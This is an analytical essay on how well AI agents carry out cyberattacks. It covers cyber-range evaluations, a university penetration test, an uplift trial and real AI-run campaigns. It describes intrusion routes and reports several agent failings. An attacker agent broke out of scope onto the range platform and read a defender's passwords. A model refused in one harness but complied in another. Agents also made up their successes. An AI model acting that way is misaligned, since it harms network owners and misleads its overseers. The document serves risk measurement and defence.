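**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all five attempts fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. At $100 per attempt, all five cost $500, but an attacker who makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success spends about $277 on average.

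The calculation assumes that every target is equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds against 30% of networks and never against the rest, its average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts are no better than one.

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues report both the average over three attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once.

| GPT-5.5 in AgentCyberRange | Average per attempt | Expected from three attempts if all tasks were equally hard | Solved at least once in three attempts |
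| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web tasks | 16.1% | 41% | 28.2% |
| Network tasks | 31.7% | 68% | 43.9% |

Repeated attempts helped considerably, but much less than the formula predicts from the average. Some tasks were nearly always too hard, however often the agent tried. Repeated attempts helped most where the agent's approach varied. For example, GPT-5.5 failed to get into a vulnerable service with a ready-made exploit in one attempt, but succeeded in another by writing its own.

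A range is also reset before every attempt, whereas a failed attempt on a real network can have lasting effects. It may crash a server or set off an alarm, and the owner may then change passwords, fix the flaw or disconnect the machine, which makes the next attempt harder. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that the owner notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within five attempts is then 46%, compared with 83% if the owner never responds.

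A real attacker can come away from a failed attempt with a map of the network or a working password, whereas an agent in a range has to start again from nothing. An attacker who doesn't care which company they attack can also make the five attempts against five different companies. An alarm at one company does little to protect the others unless they share warnings. The 83% figure is therefore more useful for estimating the threat from criminals who will attack any company than the risk to a particular company that monitors its network.

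### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, a simulated research company whose builders had not planted any route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the company after AISI disabled their cyber safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

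These counts are much clearer than the earlier ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But this is evidence of reliability on only one network, and AgentCyberRange shows that results can differ greatly between networks.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose office, management and research systems each had separate Windows accounts and administrators. Internal traffic was signed or encrypted, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and machines ran endpoint protection, software that looks for and blocks malicious activity. The agent had a connection to the network but no login details. It had to obtain the research systems' administrator password in the scrambled form that Windows stores.

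The models guessed how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test their guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which can't be the median and may be its fastest run. AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

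AISI had intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside, but a misconfigured router let them contact protected internal services straight away. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, not whether they could have got in from outside. The mistake made the test easier than AISI intended, though not necessarily less realistic, since real networks contain mistakes too.

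Zero Energy removed some of the free conditions of the earlier ranges and kept others:

| Range | Starting position | Guaranteed route | Defences | Consequence of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Yes | None | None |
| AgentCyberRange, network tasks | Address of one entry machine | Yes | Software in some networks | A simulated defender may react in some networks |
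| Zero Energy | Inside the network by mistake, without login details | No | Automatic endpoint protection | Software may block an action, but no person or AI responds |

The endpoint protection was less complete than a careful company's might be. AISI had switched off some Windows features that protect login details because they didn't work well on its virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks today. AISI still calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do, since a larger budget, better tools or a human helper might let them do more.

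Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in Irregular's shorter network attack challenges and solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards for calling a target hardened. AISI's target had a mistake in its router and lacked some Windows protections, and fixing either might have stopped the attack.

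Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that reviewed the range's security design, interprets the result similarly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Companies less well protected than Zero Energy probably have several unintended attack routes in their networks, so the lack of a planted route in the simulation should not reassure them much.

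AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network. Comparing the results would show how much of the models' success depended on starting with a foothold inside.

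## Defended networks and live networks

Zero Energy's software could block an agent's actions, but nobody was watching the network. On an actively defended network, an agent has to reach its objective before someone notices it and shuts it out. A mistake that would only waste tokens in an undefended range can then end the attack, and a slow agent gives defenders more time to respond.

### The chance that nobody responds

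Suppose each step of an attack has the same chance *d* of triggering an effective response, independently of the other steps. The chance that all *n* steps go unanswered is:

**(1 − d)^n**

If *d* is 5%, a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, goes unanswered about 19% of the time. Doubling *d* to 10% cuts that to 3%. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

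Failed attempts also count as steps, so an agent that takes 32 useful steps and makes 68 mistakes has taken 100. If each step has a 5% chance of drawing a response from defenders, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of drawing none.

An effective response requires software to flag the step, and someone to recognise that the alarm is real and act in time. If the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 50%, then *d* is 5%. Recognising real alarms can be very hard. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from real attacks.

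In a real attack, some steps are far more conspicuous than others, and the steps aren't independent, because defenders who have spotted one will probably look harder for the next. Response rates also differ between networks. Suppose defenders respond to 10% of steps on half of the networks and never respond on the other half. The average response rate is still 5% per step, but about 52% of 32-step attacks now go unanswered, because that includes every attack on the networks where defenders never respond.

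Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a company reviews its alerts once every 24 hours and an attack starts at a random time, the median run has a 64% chance of still being under way at the next review, and the fastest run has a 22% chance.

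### An AI attacker against an AI defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacking agent with and without an AI defender. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, started with an entry point and had to discover the rest of the network. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The defender could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs and isolate machines.

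The researchers used two kinds of range. In the simpler kind, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, and the researchers either put a defender on a single machine or gave defenders control of every machine. The other kind came from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds exercises for governments and armed forces. One of its networks represented a technology company, and the other represented the connected networks of a healthcare provider and a government agency. The researchers counted how many machines the attacker gained full control of on these networks.

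| Network | Defender | Attacker's result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags | 60-minute limit |
| 6 machines | On one machine | 4 of 6 flags | 60-minute limit |
| 6 machines | Covering every machine | 0 flags | 60-minute limit |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 60-minute limit |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 18 to 21 flags | 60-minute limit |
| 30 machines | Covering every machine | 0 flags | 60-minute limit |
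| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | 16 machines | About 48 h over five sessions |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 machines | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 machines | 4 h 39 min |

A defender on one machine made little difference when the attacker had other ways in. On the 30-machine network, ten web servers had the same flaw, so protecting one left nine that the attacker could still exploit.

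The zeros on that network are less impressive than they look, because defenders with control of every machine blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach any server. The scoring counts this as a perfect defence, but a company that did it would have taken its own services offline.

At the technology company, the attacker got the passwords for the whole network despite the Opus 4.6 defender. The defender had changed those passwords but left the factory-set ones on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the system's records. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the defender tripled the time the attack took. But the attacker copied the passwords at about hour 4.5, so the defender delayed that decisive step by at most four and a half hours, rather than eight.

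Alias2-mini detected the attacker at the technology company after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. (The paper gives this as ten times faster, but its figures work out to about six.) Despite the early detection, the attacker did as well as it had with no defender. Alias2-mini changed none of the passwords that mattered, and four hours in it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine.

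The contrast between 16 machines taken without defenders and none with them in the two-organisation network also exaggerates what the defenders achieved. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take the 16, while both defended runs ended within seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three machines. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, so the network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts must have kept the attacker out. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. That is better evidence of active defence, but alias2-mini's run suggests the attacker might have failed anyway.

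The researchers ran each defender only once on each of the CYBER RANGES networks, so chance could explain much of the result. Both defenders also had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrator passwords for its machines. A real security team should know its own network, but it rarely has half an hour's warning of an attack. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be discreet, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this probably makes detection look more effective than it would against a quieter attacker. They also have a commercial interest in the result. Several work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, and others work for CYBER RANGES. Alias Robotics highlights a drop in attacker success from 100% to 0% in its press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026).

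When defences kept the attacker from its intended targets, it turned to the platform running the range and to the defender's machine, which resembles the accidents at Anthropic and AISI. The researchers had to declare both out of scope in the attacker's instructions. In one run where attacker and defender shared a computer, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. Stronger defences may therefore make it more important to isolate a test properly, because they block the routes an agent is supposed to use.

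### Commercial security software and hardened ranges

Prinos and Brush tested commercial endpoint protection, which many companies already use, rather than an AI defender built for research. They installed Microsoft Defender XDR, which can respond to an attack without waiting for a person, on a test network of eight machines. They then attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated attack tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

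In early trials, the defensive system responded so strongly that several attack runs in a row produced almost no results. Alerts from earlier runs had built up until it rated the machines as high-risk, so it restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped attempts to steal passwords. Prinos and Brush began clearing the alerts after every experiment so that each attack would start afresh. A company under repeated attack would have no reason to do that, so its later attackers might face a much stronger response than the first one did. Resetting a range makes results comparable, but it removes this advantage for the defender.

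These trials do not measure how often attacks succeed against companies that use the software. Prinos and Brush also cite a study with worse results for defenders, in which Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven commercial products against four simulated attack campaigns. Most of the products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks.

AISI has added defences to its tests more slowly than models have improved. In April 2026 AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In May it still could not tell how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection in December, but AISI has not yet published results from a range where a person or an AI responds to the attack.

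Zero Energy shows that good design alone may not be enough. The NCSC had reviewed the network without finding a complete route to the objective, Diario TI reports, and AISI had expected no publicly available model to solve it in 2026. The models also solved it without internet access, according to Mathur, so they could not look up techniques or download new tools during the attack. But the result is not evidence that they could have got past a capable security team, as Haigh points out in Help Net Security's account.

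Irregular has measured something closer to that skill. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its short evasion challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 85%. If these challenges are representative, the newer model is better at attacking but no harder to detect. The 52% can't be converted into a value for *d*, because a complete attack combines many actions and Irregular's challenges test skills separately.

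Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect detection to get harder. Older automated attacks repeat the same actions on every machine, so defenders who learn to recognise one attack can stop the rest, whereas an agent can act differently each time. Attackers could also run so many agents at once that defenders cannot keep up with the alerts. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave. However, the agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were conspicuous even when instructed not to be.

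Human defenders are rare in tests like these. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with five people who had experience analysing computer logs. The people could choose only from a fixed list of actions, and five is too few to show how a professional team would perform.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

Researchers can get permission to attack a real network instead of building a realistic one. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using the computer science network of a large research university. The network had no planted flaws and contained about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Outsiders could not reach five of the subnets directly.

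The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to take part. The professionals and the agents started with the same kind of machine and an account with a student's permissions, so the study partly tested what an insider could do. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the first ten hours of the agents' work.

The rules banned anything that might damage data, interrupt services or deceive people. A researcher watched every agent in real time and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The researchers saw no out-of-scope actions. The test agents of 2026 have a worse record, but the agents in this study used weaker models and were constantly supervised.

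ARTEMIS is software that Lin and colleagues wrote to coordinate several AI agents. A supervising agent assigns tasks to the others, and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers tried one version that used only GPT-5 and another that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They scored each finding on its technical difficulty and severity.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity score | Difficulty score | Total |
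| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends partly on the scoring's reward for difficulty, which matters little to an attacker who just wants access. On severity alone, ARTEMIS would still have come second, behind a different professional. The overall winner had an advantage, having examined the university's public systems before receiving a starting machine. There were too few participants for Lin and colleagues to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

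The software used to run the model greatly affected the results. GPT-5 found more vulnerabilities in ARTEMIS than in Codex, which stopped after less than 20 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A test that runs a model in only one program can therefore underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how often it refuses.

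ARTEMIS reported more false findings than the professionals did. In one case it reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. This kind of mistake wastes a client's time in a penetration test, and in a real attack it may lead the attacker to base the next several steps on access that doesn't exist.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a remote-control page that let them run code on Windows machines. ARTEMIS found the same page, but reported only minor faults in it and moved on. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not open its page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have been able to exploit these flaws but not to recognise where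 to look, much like the agents in AgentCyberRange.

The study's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS and $60 for a professional. But the $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh. The version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, so it was hardly cheaper than a professional. In the first ten hours, each valid finding cost roughly $30 with the $18 version and $66 with the $59 version. Model prices and abilities have changed a great deal since 2025, so these figures mainly show why cost and performance should be taken from the same system.

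The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues name this as a limitation. Because the network was real, the study gave a realistic picture of which machines an agent could reach and what weaknesses it would find, but it could not measure whether the agent would have been stopped. Measuring that would require staff to respond as usual, and if they shut the agent out after an hour, the researchers would learn much less about what else it could have found.

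### Do undefended ranges exaggerate the danger?

They exaggerate the danger to an organisation that responds quickly. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Opus 4.6 contained an attack within 48 minutes, and Microsoft's software, once on high alert, slowed an automated attacker almost to a stop. Even a defender that loses can reduce the damage. The one at the technology company limited the attacker to 6 machines instead of 11.

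Many organisations don't respond like that. Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic contacted after its test incidents had noticed the attack. An organisation can also have serious weaknesses without being especially careless. The university scanned its machines for flaws every month and had deadlines for fixing them, yet each of the ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them administrator-level access or something close to it. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which were spotted by only one or two people, so there were probably others that nobody found.

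Haigh thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He expects open-weight models to have the same ability during 2027, Diario TI reports. His advice includes monitoring continuously, responding quickly and being able to isolate compromised systems while essential services keep running, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, which suggests that many organisations haven't followed it.

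Both claims can be partly right across a whole population of companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes over 30% of weak networks when nobody responds and 5% when a capable team does, and that 60% of companies have no such team. The agent then succeeds against 20% of companies overall, so the 30% measured on an undefended range overstates the overall rate by half. But 30% is the right figure for companies without a team, and they suffer nine out of ten successful attacks. The overall estimate depends heavily on the share of companies without a team, and none of these studies measures how many organisations would respond in time.

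## What people achieve with AI: a controlled trial and recorded campaigns

In most of these tests, an agent worked alone on a target that researchers had chosen. In a real campaign, a person picks the victims, sets up the agent and decides what to do with any access it gains. A randomised trial can measure how much AI adds to that person's abilities. Records of real attacks can almost never measure this, but they show what happens on systems that nobody prepared for a test.

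### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND's trial to find out how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. The 157 participants were a mix of novices and people with technical experience, and Aguirre and colleagues gave half of them access to AI models. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete attack broken into a series of questions. These covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

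The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and so had to carry out the advice themselves.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |
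| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The speed figures are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who succeeded. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they probably took longer than the others, which would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

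### How large an effect the trial could detect

Chance could plausibly explain a difference that isn't statistically significant. AI may still have had an effect, since a trial this small is more likely to miss a real one. If 40% of people could finish the easiest chain without AI, AI would have to raise that to about 62% for a trial with about 78 people in each group to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

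The novice result is based on fewer people. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. If 20% of novices finish without AI and 38% finish with it, a trial of that size would detect the 18-point gain only about 40% of the time. An observed gain of 18 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because the estimates for both groups could be wrong. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this comparison limited evidence that novices gain more.

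The trial shows that 2025 chatbots didn't make the harder chains easy for most people, but it can't rule out a small but important effect. Even if none of 78 people finished a chain, the true success rate could be almost 4%. A 2% rate would matter little to someone planning a single attack, but if 10,000 people tried, about 200 would succeed.

The trial also could not measure whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack, since everyone in it had agreed to try. But novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If AI keeps beginners from giving up, it could raise the number of attacks even if those beginners remain fairly unskilled.

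### Refusals

Half of the 78 participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, which slowed them down. Of those who were refused, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups.

The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. That measure is right for a beginner who uses an ordinary chatbot, but it probably understates the uplift for an attacker who finds a model that doesn't refuse. To measure the difference, researchers would need another group of participants using models without safeguards. Most of AISI's capability tests run without safeguards, which is one reason their results look more alarming than the trial's.

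### Why the result doesn't carry over to agents

A person using a chatbot has to understand the advice at each step, enter the right command and notice when something has gone wrong. A novice can fail at any of these even when the advice is good. A coding agent runs the commands and reads the results itself.

Sperisen and colleagues retried the challenges with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent still solved every challenge, including some that participants had failed to solve in eight hours with a chatbot.

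If novices almost never finish a hard chain alone and an agent almost always does, the agent's uplift approaches 100 percentage points for any novice who can install and start it. On the same chain, the uplift from a 2025 chatbot was close to zero. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find the installation daunting, though a chatbot can help with that too.

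In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had left on a target, so the attack was probably faster and cheaper than it would have been on a clean system. A real attacker could benefit in the same way if a company hadn't cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

A contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, suggests the opposite of RAND's tentative result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

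The contest was much larger than RAND's trial. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, it lasted 72 hours, and the analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams that supervised AI agents, across 36 challenges. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Those that entered with their own agents may have differed from the others in skill, equipment or determination, so their better results can't all be credited to AI.

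Cisco's security research group, Talos, sees a pattern among real attackers similar to the one in the contest. Some use AI to build tools that do little and that they can't improve, while sophisticated attackers build effective platforms for breaking into systems or find a steady supply of zero-days.

These results may be compatible. If a task is easy enough for an expert to finish without AI, only novices have room to improve. RAND's 18-point gain came from the easiest chain. On a harder task, the AI may get most of the way and then need someone who can spot its mistake. As agents need less correction, experts' advantage should shrink, at least for attacks the agent can finish alone.

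### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic can see what some real attackers ask its models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the attack methods catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
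| --- | --- |
| Developing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security tools | About 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers in the study used AI to prepare, and few used it to move around inside a network. They may have preferred to do that part themselves, or never got far enough to need help with it. Anthropic may also have banned some of them while they were still preparing. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models of the time were of little use for the later stages.

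Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and methods, up to 35 on how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 on the actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

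The study included an account only if Anthropic had detected it, banned it and knew enough about its methods to classify them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in the share of riskier accounts. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 to 1.28. For detection to explain all of that, Anthropic must have become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change in one year, though not impossible for a company that was actively looking for such accounts. Some of the rise probably reflects a real change in what attackers did.

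The mix of activities changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests to identify user accounts on a system, which usually mean the attacker is already inside it, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This could mean that unskilled people can now do dangerous things with AI, or that some attackers were more skilled than they appeared. Claude judged each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who gives an agent a short instruction may look much like a beginner. The score also measures how harmful someone's use of AI was or might have been, rather than how much AI added to what they could do, so a skilled attacker could score highly for an operation they could have run without it.

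The data don't fully support Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. The study doesn't report how many of the 832 attackers succeeded, and it has no comparison group. It also leaves out anyone who avoided detection or used another company's model.

### GTG-1002

One of the banned attackers, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got the maximum risk score. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025 and traced it to the group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). It got into a small number of them. Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only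 a handful of times during each attack.

Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that a hacker had used the same tool, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 companies, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). In Anthropic's view, GTG-1002 stood out for how many stages of an attack the agent linked together by itself.

In the attack that Guru and colleagues describe, people set the overall direction. The agent mapped the targets, exploited a flaw in a public-facing server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It then gathered tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download.

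If AI really did 80–90% of the work and human labour was the main limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks, because each would take only a fifth to a tenth as much of the team's time. This doesn't mean each attack would be more likely to succeed.

Anthropic can observe only the work that passes through its own models. It may have missed hours that people spent choosing targets, preparing tools or studying stolen data elsewhere, in which case the 80–90% figure for the AI's share of the work is too high. The agent also made things up, including passwords. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes Anthropic as saying that this required "careful validation of all claimed results", which added to the work.

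PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes objections from two security experts. Dan Tentler, co-founder of Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the models would work so well for these attackers when they so often frustrate everyone else. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI would speed up attacks and reduce labour costs for a tiny fraction of attackers, but he didn't think it changed the threat meaningfully.

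Later agents have completed long attacks on AISI's ranges without help, which weakens Tentler's doubt about what the models can do. But his request for evidence was reasonable, and tests in 2026 can't confirm how much of the work a model did in 2025. Rudis's objection depends on how many attackers adopt these methods. If only a few espionage groups do, the labour they save may make little difference to most companies.

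### The October 2026 campaign

A year later, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. He found about two dozen that hackers were using and could watch the agents work.

Reuters reported Fagerland's findings on 19 October, in a story that NDTV republished as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The most active hacker started on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Fagerland estimated that the computing cost roughly $5,000.

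Using the round numbers:

- **success rate:** 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%
- **cost per attempt:** $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4
- **cost per breach:** $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

NorForge's other figures are fairly consistent with these. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) gives an average cost of about $5 per task, including failures and tasks that ended early. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that NorForge tracked 1,269 attack projects by three hackers or groups, with an average success rate of about 10%. The Chinese-speaking hacker accounted for 1,139 of the projects.

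TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that the $50 is an estimate of what the models' text cost, which nobody has confirmed from a bill. It also leaves out the hacker's own time and any cost of turning access into money.

Even if the agents' success rate fell to 1%, at $4 per attempt a breach would cost about $400, which a criminal could easily recover from a shop that handles card payments. Better protection for most sites would greatly reduce the number of victims, but it wouldn't necessarily make the attacks unprofitable.

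The time involved shows more clearly what the agents added. Reuters says successful intrusions took around 23 hours, while TechRadar gives that figure as the average for all attempts. If TechRadar is right, the agents did about 27,600 hours of work in three weeks, with roughly 50 attacks running at any time. One person working full time would need about 14 years to put in the same hours. An experienced hacker might work much faster or skip unpromising sites, so this comparison doesn't measure the true uplift. But the agents clearly let one person attempt far more targets, and the number of targets is the factor in expected loss that can increase the most.

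The count of breaches may be too high, because it comes from activity in the hackers' control panels and agents sometimes report successes they haven't had. The Next Web could not confirm all of the intrusions. Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged being hit, and Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was investigating a report about a supplier's site. If a fifth of the claimed breaches weren't real, the cost of each real one would rise only from $50 to about $62. Fagerland found only hackers who had left their control panels open to the internet, and more careful hackers may get different results.

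Fagerland thinks this hacker used the Claude Code software with V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If so, Anthropic's models may not have handled the requests, and a study of accounts banned by Anthropic could have missed the campaign.

### Why 8% isn't a measure of the agents' skill

The campaign's success rate combines two things, apart from whether the agents could reach the sites at all:

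**share of sites breached = share with a usable weakness × agents' success against those sites**

Very different combinations give the same result, and they have different implications for what a better agent could do.

| Sites with a usable weakness | Agents' success against weak sites | Breaches among 1,200 sites | Breaches if the agents never missed a weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 83% | 100 | 120 |
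| 20% | 42% | 100 | 240 |
| 50% | 17% | 100 | 600 |

If only 10% of the sites were vulnerable, the agents had already breached nearly all of those, and a better model would breach few more on the same list. If half were vulnerable, a better model could breach six times as many as the agents did. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to examine the 1,100 sites that the agents failed to breach.

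In Luo and colleagues' test on prepared servers, all of which had a serious flaw, the best model broke into 69% of them. If the October agents were equally good, about 12% of the shops had a usable weakness. This is only a guess, because the models, the time allowed and the kinds of weakness were all different.

The two factors also depend on each other, because some attackers can find and use weaknesses that others miss. In one case the agents found nothing wrong with a large company's public application. They then searched for related systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported using a subtle flaw in it to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, was impressed. A less persistent attacker would probably have concluded that the company was secure.

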